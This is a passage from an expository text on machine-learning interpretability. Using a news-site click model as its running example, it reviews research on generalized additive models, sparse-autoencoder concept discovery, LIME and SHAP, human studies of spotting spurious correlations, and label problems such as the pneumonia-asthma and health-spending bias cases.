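Engineers can avoid approximate explanations by using a model that people can read directly. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s medical project behind the best-known argument for doing so. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

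Another team member's method learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied asthmatics the care that was keeping them alive.

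The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women if they had also received especially intensive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

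Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a *generalized additive model*:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The function g converts the predicted risk to a scale such as log-odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature that a doctor can view as a graph, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model had 46 curves and 10 heat maps. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, two methods that are much harder to read. In a second study, on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it performed about as well as boosted trees.

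The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. Someone had apparently recorded all such rates as zero, meaning "normal".

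The asthma pattern has more in common with clickbait than with a leaked ID. A patient's history of asthma is known before the prediction, and the link with survival holds in new data as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way. The problem is the label, which records who died after the usual care, whereas the hospital needs to know who would die without it. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. A doctor can distinguish between these uses, which held-out accuracy can't, but only if asthma appears in the model or its explanation.

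A news site could use an additive model in the same way, even if it ranks articles with a neural network. An editor would see the earlier finding, that clicks peak at a moderate level of concreteness, as a hump-shaped curve. The curves would show the patterns in the click log, and the neural network has probably learned much the same ones. But this works best when each column has a clear meaning, as "asthma" does, and raw headlines don't include a column that measures how much they tease the reader.

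### From words to concepts

The headlines "What She Found In The Attic Changed Everything" and "This One Ingredient Ruins Your Coffee" both withhold the main fact, but they share no words. An explanation that lists influential words might highlight "What" and "She" in the first and "This" and "One" in the second, and nobody would remove those words from a model on that evidence.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method that looks for concepts instead. It starts from each text's *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent its meaning. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to mix many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* converts the embedding e into a longer or shorter list of features z, and then tries to reconstruct the embedding from them:

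$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})\bigr), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the W and b values to make the reconstruction ê as close as possible to e. TopK keeps only the k largest values, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Since the autoencoder can use only a few features for each text, the features often represent single concepts. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* suggests thinking of the features as tags on each text.

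For headlines, Movva and colleagues used two autoencoders, one with 256 features and at most 8 active at once, and another with 32 features and at most 4 active at once. They took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates from each of 14,128 Upworthy tests and used the lasso to pick 20 features that predicted which of the two had the higher click rate.

To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4o ten headlines that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept that the first group had and the second lacked. They generated three candidate names for each feature. A smaller model then labelled 200 headlines using each name, and the researchers kept the name whose labels best matched the feature.

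A predictive feature could be useless to a reader if its name describes it poorly. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power is lost by using a good name in place of the feature. Suppose headlines with a feature win 20 percentage points more often than those without it. If the name matches the feature with at least 95% precision and recall, and each is absent from at least 90% of headlines, the loss is at most 0.05/0.9, or about 6 points. Headlines that fit the name must then win at least 14 points more often than those that don't.

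The final check used about 4,400 pairs that had played no part in training. Upworthy sometimes reused a headline in several tests, so the researchers made sure that no headline appeared in both the training and held-out data. Of the 20 concepts, 15 still had a statistically significant link with clicks when considered together. These are some of them, with the difference in how often headlines won with and without the concept:

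| Concept | Difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Photography, images or visual representations | +26 |
| Situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment | +16 |
| Being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +16 |
| A female subject and her personal journey | +14 |
| A surprising or unexpected action or outcome | +13 |
| A question put directly to the reader | −12 |
| Collective human responsibility or action | −13 |
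| Actions that benefit a community | −16 |

A simple model using all 20 concepts predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for an earlier set of five hypotheses about the same data.

"Withholds information" isn't among the 15. The closest are the two about surprise, but a headline can mention a surprise and also reveal what it was. One competing method, which prompts a language model to propose hypotheses directly, produced a somewhat closer match, "implies a personal story or anecdote that invites curiosity". An embedding may capture what a headline mentions better than what it leaves out, although these results don't establish that. The finding on questions is also a warning to reviewers, because many people think of questions as typical clickbait, yet Upworthy's readers clicked on them less.

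In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering concepts nobody has thought of but less useful for detecting known ones. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than simpler ones trained directly on the language model's representations. An editor who already suspects that a model rewards headlines for withholding information can therefore skip the autoencoder and have people or a language model label the headlines. Even when an autoencoder has suggested a concept, Peng and colleagues recommend relabelling the data using only the concept's name, to test the claim without relying on the original feature.

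An average can also hide opposite effects. For example, teasing might increase clicks on celebrity stories but reduce them on obituaries. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method of Movva and colleagues so that researchers can account for conditions such as a story's topic when selecting features.

Concepts can also replace the original features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses named features to build a classifier that detects AI-written text. A site could try building a model that predicts clicks from text in the same way, so that editors could see the weight of each concept.

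### Checking that the model uses the concept

The concepts Movva and colleagues found explain the click data, but the site's ranking model may not have learned all of them. The simplest way to study the model itself is to use its predicted click rates as the label instead of the recorded clicks. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains the autoencoder on a classifier's internal activations. Its tool then ranks the features by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and mistakes, so users know which to examine first.

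Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that the difference between data and model can be large. They gave a language model examples without labels and asked it to propose superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns linked to a label in one part of the data and again in another. For each remaining pattern, a language model rewrote texts to remove it while preserving their meaning, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier relied on the pattern, its confidence in the linked label should have dropped after the edit.

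They tested this on pairs of sentences, which a classifier must label by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. With the edits, they confirmed that BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of them and its successor RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, made the odds of a particular label about ten times as high, but neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show what a model has learned.

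When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edits by hand, 94 had preserved the correct label. An edit can change more than intended, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so it may overstate the effect of each one. The method can only test concepts that code can detect. A program can look for "won't believe", but it can't easily decide whether a headline has left out the main fact, so a person or a language model has to judge each headline before and after the edit.

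Clickbait also differs from these shortcuts because editing a headline can change the correct prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava's edits keep the correct answer the same, so a good classifier's prediction shouldn't change. But if an editor changes "You won't believe what the mayor found" to "Mayor finds mould in town hall", fewer people may click. A drop in the predicted click rate from 6% to 4% confirms that the model rewards the tease, but doesn't show that it is wrong about clicks.

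They also tried retraining the classifier. One method trained it alongside a small model given only the confirmed shortcuts. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, to 65%, on a test where a common shortcut fails, and reduced accuracy on the original task by no more than 1.2 points. Another method worked better on a dataset of toxic comments.

### A procedure for inspecting a click model

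The news site's engineers and editors could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Explain a varied set of predictions.** They should include the headlines that the model ranks highest, because those are the ones that readers will see, along with a random sample. For a model with named columns, SHAP is a sensible choice. For text, LIME's word lists are a quick first look.

2. **Aggregate the explanations.** The engineers average the attributions, using a fixed set of plain headlines as the comparison. They then group the words into concepts, either by labelling headlines for concepts they suspect or by using an autoencoder to look for others.

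3. **Compare the results with what should matter.** Editors can write down beforehand what they think a good ranking should reward, such as a subject the reader follows. This makes it harder to rationalise whatever the explanations show. For each unexpected feature, they ask whether the site knows it before the click, whether its link with clicks will hold for future readers, and whether they want to reward it. Withheld information fails only the third. Experiments with human reviewers, rather than the procedure itself, have to show how reliably people notice such problems.

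4. **Edit the input.** The editors write plain versions of a few hundred teasing headlines, keeping the subject and length as similar as they can, and teasing versions of some plain ones. If the model's scores consistently fall in the first case and rise in the second, it rewards teasing.

5. **Retrain.** The engineers remove a leaked column or penalise the unwanted concept, then repeat the first four steps, because the new model may have switched to related cues.

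6. **Test against a measure other than clicks.** In the running example, removing the bait feature leaves the model ranking headlines at random, so clicks fall and a test on clicks would reject the change. If the site instead asks people who clicked whether they were glad they read the article, the share who say yes should rise from 33% to 46%. By the earlier formula, about 170 answers in each group are enough to detect this. If only one in a hundred people who click responds, the site needs about 17,000 clicks per group. The people who respond may not be typical, so it should also watch whether readers in each group keep coming back over the following months.

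## Whether people shown explanations find the fault

A list of influential words protects a news site only if someone reads it and objects to the words on it. Researchers have tested this by showing people explanations of models with known faults and counting how many noticed the faults. In the 2016 tests of LIME, most did. People did much worse in later studies, which included faults that were harder to see.

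### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues started from their classifier for newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, which relied on message headers such as "Posting". Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. To test how well it would work outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. They also trained a second version after removing many misleading features by hand.

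| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With equal numbers of pages on each subject, guessing would score 50%, and outside the newsgroups the original classifier did not do much better. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original classifier.

The researchers then recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw six posts and, side by side, up to six words per post that influenced each classifier, then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. One hundred workers took each of four versions of the test. The explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method that deletes the most influential words one by one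 until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, LIME's procedure for choosing varied examples.

Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. The choice of posts mattered a great deal; six chosen at random would all lack "Posting" about 23% of the time.

No workers saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by another team, where people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. This suggests that raw examples aren't enough, but the people in that study had a different task.

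In a second experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten influential words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. They didn't know that the web pages existed. Ten workers began, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each one, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then reviewed each of the ten results, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, and the gain was larger when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random.

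Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words. Of these, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers, and 68 were chosen by all of them.

This is encouraging for a news site, because people with no technical training fixed a model and largely agreed on how. But "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so deleting it does no harm. Editors would probably agree much less about which words to delete from a model that favors teasing headlines.

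### Wolves in the snow

In the best-known of the 2016 experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that had influenced the prediction, and answered the same questions.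 Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Twelve students had already suspected the snow after seeing only ten pictures, although they had other theories too. Asking people how a classifier works probably encourages them to look for something odd, and an explanation showing that only the snow mattered in a picture of a wolf is about as clear as an explanation can be.

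### Reviewers who never miss

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated reviewers, using product reviews to which they added ten artificial features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of reviews in one class (positive or negative) and 10% in the other, so it seemed to predict the class. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes. The researchers then looked for pairs of models whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%.

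A simulated reviewer looked at some explanations from each model, discounted any artificial features in them, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, this worked best with LIME and submodular pick. In another simulation, the researchers labelled a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and tested whether explanations revealed which predictions depended on them. LIME outperformed three alternatives for every model tested.

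These results are good evidence that LIME identifies the relevant words. For simple models that used no more than ten words per review, it also recovered over 90% of those words. But a simulated reviewer recognises every bad feature it sees, and we can't assume that an editor would.

In all the 2016 experiments, the researchers knew the fault beforehand, and in the photograph test they had planted it. The participants weren't told about it, but snow and "Posting" are easy to see and name.

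### When the fault is unknown or invisible

An engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class, so that a model could learn to recognise the class by the artefact.

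To confirm that a model had learned this shortcut, the researchers added the artefact to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the artefact's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whichever class and whichever of the three artefacts they tested.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** produces a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a prediction. They tried four methods of this kind.
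- **Concept activation** measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with example images.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that had the most influence on a prediction.

They compared heatmaps using a similarity score. Random images score below 0.1, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and scores above 0.75 indicate high similarity. The ranges below cover all four attribution methods and all three sets of images.

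| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap and the artefact's true location | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Faulty and sound models' heatmaps, images without the artefact | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Faulty and sound models' heatmaps, images with the artefact | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Blur is also hard to notice in the image itself, so even an accurate heatmap might only suggest that the model was using the background.

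The second row is important because an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may never generate an explanation for an image that contains one. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the heatmaps of faulty and sound models did differ. But an engineer normally has only one model and can't make that comparison. Two sound models would presumably differ somewhat as well.

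The third row concerns false alarms. The heatmaps often highlighted a tag in the image even if the model ignored it. With the simplest attribution method, heatmaps of dogs matched the tag slightly better for the model without the fault than for the faulty one, at 0.76 against 0.71. An engineer relying on those heatmaps could easily have rejected the model without the fault.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. If one model in ten is faulty, and a reviewer objects to 80% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones, then in 1,000 reviews they will make 80 correct objections and 270 mistaken ones. More than three-quarters of the objections are wrong, and engineers would soon learn to ignore them.

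Concept activation was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but missed the blur even then. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. Training-point ranking could also reveal the artefact, but only if the engineer chose to explain an image that contained it.

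Software can also propose concepts by cutting images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What 200 people recommended

The same study included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a random group of them about possible artefacts and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

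| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and concept activation had a median below the midpoint for the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know what to look for.

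The results in the table are slightly more favorable to explanations than that. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the faulty model, but a company that launches any model its reviewers are unsure about would still have launched it.

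People who got a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model 4, higher than they rated the sound one. Knowing that a model may have a hidden fault evidently doesn't help much without a way to check for it.

### A classifier that reads explanations

In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations contain enough information to reveal a fault, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier.

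They used two sets of simple computer-generated shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 60, where it had to judge from a single explanation whether a model was faulty. Guessing would be right half the time.

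| Type of explanation | First set of shapes | Second set of shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps even when the image had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps contain no obvious sign that a person could use.

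They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a toy test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching a known artefact, close to the perfect score of 1. Their own classifier was only 51% accurate with the same heatmaps, correctly showing that the noise was useless. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the score must depend heavily on the set-up. It is safer to compare scores within one experiment than to treat any particular value as good or bad.

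However, the reply shows less than its title suggests. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all had the same artefact as those in the test. An engineer who could assemble such a training set would already know about the artefact. To find an unknown fault, a classifier would have to recognise one that it had never trained on. The reply also does not challenge the experiment with 200 people, and Cardozo and colleagues describe the information as often imperceptible to humans.

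### Explanations that reassure

An explanation can also make people trust a model more than they should. Ribeiro and colleagues cited earlier findings that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated decisions, and they saw this as an advantage. In one of their examples, an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They argued that this explanation should increase trust in the classifier despite the wrong answer, because the mistake was reasonable.

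That reaction may be right for the guitar, but it could mislead an editor. If the first few explanations of a click model list "senator" and "budget", the editor may become less wary before reaching the headlines where teasing determines the score.

People can also miss a model's mistakes even when the model is readable. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants had trouble debugging a simple linear model of house prices, even though they could see its weights. They also cite a study in which heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting what it would do with new images. In another, heatmaps were no more effective than similar examples from the training data.

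Part of the difficulty may be that a single importance score combines several things. For *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) created artificial loan data in which the length of an applicant's credit history mattered almost only in combination with the number of recent credit inquiries. SHAP gave credit history an importance of 7.56, which made it look like a strong influence on its own. When the researchers generated new data without the inquiries and trained another model, the score fell to 0.44.

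Their method separates these roles by measuring how steeply the model's output changes with a feature, how much that slope varies between cases, how curved the relationship is, and how far it depends on other features. The first measure adds little to SHAP, since the two had a correlation of 0.96 on a housing dataset. The last showed that the effect of credit history depended on inquiries. A news site could use it to find out, for instance, that celebrity stories score highly mainly when they have teasing headlines. These tests involved no human reviewers, though, and four numbers per feature might be too many for an editor, even if they help an engineer.

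### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Software can look for patterns across more explanations than a person could read. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), for example, groups similar heatmaps so that each group ideally represents one of the model's strategies. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on nine image datasets with known shortcuts.

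The conditions were deliberately difficult. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and as few as ten images in a given class went against the shortcut. In one dataset, the colour of a tissue sample revealed which hospital it came from, and the hospital usually predicted whether the sample contained cancer. The model was 99% accurate on validation images but 55% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and cancer status.

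SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine datasets. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images where the shortcut was background brightness. On photographs of faces with a watermark, where the shortcut was how solid the watermark looked, it marked 30 unsmiling faces as having a solid one, but only six did. It failed altogether when the shortcut was the person's gender, which a model infers from many small cues. Teasing in headlines is much more like gender than like brightness, because it also depends on many small cues.

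Delzer and Bender got these results even though they already knew what the shortcuts were. They tried many settings and had to draw the groups by hand, because automatic grouping almost never worked. They doubt that someone without their knowledge could have reproduced some of the successes.

In two of the failures, however, SpRAy found patterns that an engineer would be glad to know about, though neither was the shortcut the researchers wanted to find. In one set of tissue images, it grouped together pictures with a black bar across them, which by chance all belonged to one class. In photographs that the model had to sort by hair colour, SpRAy formed groups by background colour.

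Delzer and Bender also compared ways of repairing the models. The most consistent method changes an image just enough to alter the model's answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. On one version of the watermark dataset, this raised average accuracy across the groups from 51% to 80%. The method was the best on six of the nine datasets but made no difference on one set of tissue images.

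The teacher represented a human expert but was another model, trained on data without the shortcut, so the result shows what a very reliable reviewer could achieve. Several competing methods required labels showing which images contained the shortcut, and they generally did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, one method lowered the model's average accuracy from 73% to 69%.

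### From sounds to a list of concepts

The most promising recent results come from audio, where researchers have combined explanations with language models. This work builds on an experiment in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), in which Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues added coughs to every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The model's AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

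The explanation method works much like LIME, but it silences short stretches of a recording instead of deleting words. The resulting importance curve located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, a model trained on the original recordings put most weight on the word "great" but also gave some to a cough. A reviewer who saw that curve might raise a false alarm.

The same experiments cast doubt on a common way of checking explanations without people. This check masks the parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. On drum recordings, it rated SHAP the best method, but the known positions of the drum beats showed SHAP was the worst.

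In the later study, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) turned such curves into verbal descriptions. They kept only the most important tenth of each recording and had six audio-language models describe it. A language model then used the descriptions of 30 recordings per class to list the concepts that recurred in that class but not in others. A concept stayed on the list only if at least three of the six audio models supported it.

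They tested this on five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause and laughter. For each pair, one model learned from recordings that contained both sounds. Each accuracy figure below is the average of the model's accuracy on the target sound and its accuracy on everything else.

| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with both | Accuracy without the accompanying sound | Relevant concept on the list |
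|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | None |

The models had learned four of the five shortcuts, since all but the dog model did worse without the accompanying sound. The method clearly named three of the four and described the fourth, wind, vaguely. For the dog model, it correctly found nothing about clocks, and Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms.

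A person reading the lists might have raised some, though. For a model that had learned applause without laughter, the list included "explosion" and "beep", and more of the audio models supported "beep" than "applause". The researchers traced the beeps to music that their editing had cut short. The experiment scored the lists against known answers instead of asking people to find the fault. An auditor would probably question "male speech" as evidence of a car, but might accept "laughter" as a sound that naturally goes with applause.

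### Which faults a news site would probably catch

The reading-time leak in the click model should be among the easiest faults to find, because it has a plain name and dominates every explanation. The traces of different sources in the breast-cancer data are among the hardest, as difficult to recognise as the blurred backgrounds.

Clickbait falls somewhere between these. "Won't believe" is as easy to spot as "Posting", but a tease that relies on pronouns and missing names is harder to spot. Combining many explanations into concepts can help, although a concept's name may be too vague to alarm anyone, as "continuous sound" was.

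Combining explanations also helps reviewers find rare cues. If a phrase appears in 1% of headlines, ten random explanations have about a 10% chance of including it, and a reviewer would need to read 230 to have a 90% chance of seeing it. A summary of the whole log would always include the phrase, though it might be far down the list.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than technical training. Workers who knew a little about religion could improve a text classifier, while a group in which half had trained models failed to reject a faulty dog classifier. The comparison is rough because the tasks and faults differed so much. But it suggests that the site should have experienced editors read the explanations, starting with a list of specific suspicions. In the experiment with 200 people, the clearest rejection came from those who knew what might be wrong and had a tool that tested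 for it by name.

The site could also test how well its own editors find faults. Engineers could copy the click log and change some non-clicks to clicks where the headline begins with a number, so that a model trained on the copy learns to favour such headlines. They would then give editors explanations of this model and of an ordinary one, without saying which was which. The share of editors who object to the numbers would measure how often they catch this kind of fault in the altered model and how often they see one that isn't there in the ordinary model.

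## What explanations miss when the label itself is wrong

An editor could catch every planted fault in such a test and still approve a model trained on the wrong label. An explanation describes how a model's output depends on its inputs. The formulas for LIME and SHAP use only the model's predictions for various inputs, so they don't measure how the label relates to what the site wants.

### Two sites with identical explanations

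Suppose two news sites have the same click log as in the running example, with a CTR of 4% for plain headlines and 6% for teasing headlines, which withhold information. On the first site, the articles behind the teasing headlines satisfy 30% of the readers who click, as before. On the second site, those articles are better and satisfy 80%.

| Satisfied clicks per 1,000 showings | Plain | Withholds information |
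|---|---|---|
| First site | 28 | 18 |
| Second site | 28 | 48 |

Engineers at the two sites would train the same model, with the same weight of +0.43, and get the same explanation for every headline. Yet putting the teasing headlines first harms readers at the first site and helps them at the second. Engineers train the model on the log and compute the explanation from the model, so the explanation can't contain any information about satisfaction that isn't in the log.

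*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves a similar result about choosing the best of several options when cheap but possibly biased scores are available and human checks cost money. For any method that relies on the scores alone, two situations can produce exactly the same observations but have different best options, so collecting more scores doesn't help. In the paper's simulation with a biased automated judge, the strategy without human checks picked the best option 0% of the time. That is worse than guessing, presumably because the judge consistently overrated another option.

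An explanation can still expose a bad label if its reader knows something that isn't in the data. Doctors could object to the asthma term in the pneumonia model because they knew asthmatics had received intensive care. Similarly, an editor has to recognise that "withholds information" wins clicks without pleasing readers. An editor at the second site who made the same objection would be wrong, and nothing in the explanation would show the mistake.

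### The argument from incompleteness

A serious counterargument is that people need explanations most when the objective is incomplete. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that some systems don't need explanations, and that the need arises when people can't fully formalise the problem they want to solve. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as the noise in an estimate based on too little data, which statisticians can quantify. A consideration missing from the objective creates a bias that nobody has quantified. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. They describe explanations as one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

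Lipton (2016) reaches a similar view in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Most metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct labels. If such metrics covered everything people cared about, people would have little reason to ask for an interpretation as well, so the request suggests that the metric leaves something out. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to find productive workers ethically and legally, but engineers usually can't optimise ethics or legality directly.

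Much of this argument holds, because an explanation does give people a chance to apply knowledge that no metric captures. But it only establishes that people need something besides the metric, and explanations may not provide it. An explanation of the cholesterol system might list a patient's current cholesterol, weight and dose, which are all good reasons for a prediction about cholesterol. The system's objective ignores whether patients follow their treatment, and a list of what the model uses wouldn't show that omission. A doctor might notice it, but without help from the explanation.

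Lipton warns that explanations produced after the fact can mislead, especially if people design them to placate an audience. Lipton compares them to admissions decisions that cite "leadership" but disguise discrimination. Even a readable weight can be hard to interpret. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has data on who is old, very young or immunodeficient. Lipton's first suggestion for future work is to develop richer loss functions and performance metrics, which would mean repairing the objective directly.

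Doshi-Velez and Kim also list ad servers among the systems that they say don't need explanations, either because unacceptable results have no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system. Ad servers are a surprising example, because a system that selects ads by predicted clicks has much the same incomplete objective as the news site's ranking model.

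### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

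The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its makers deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

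The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and the algorithm predicted it about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm against that label would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike.

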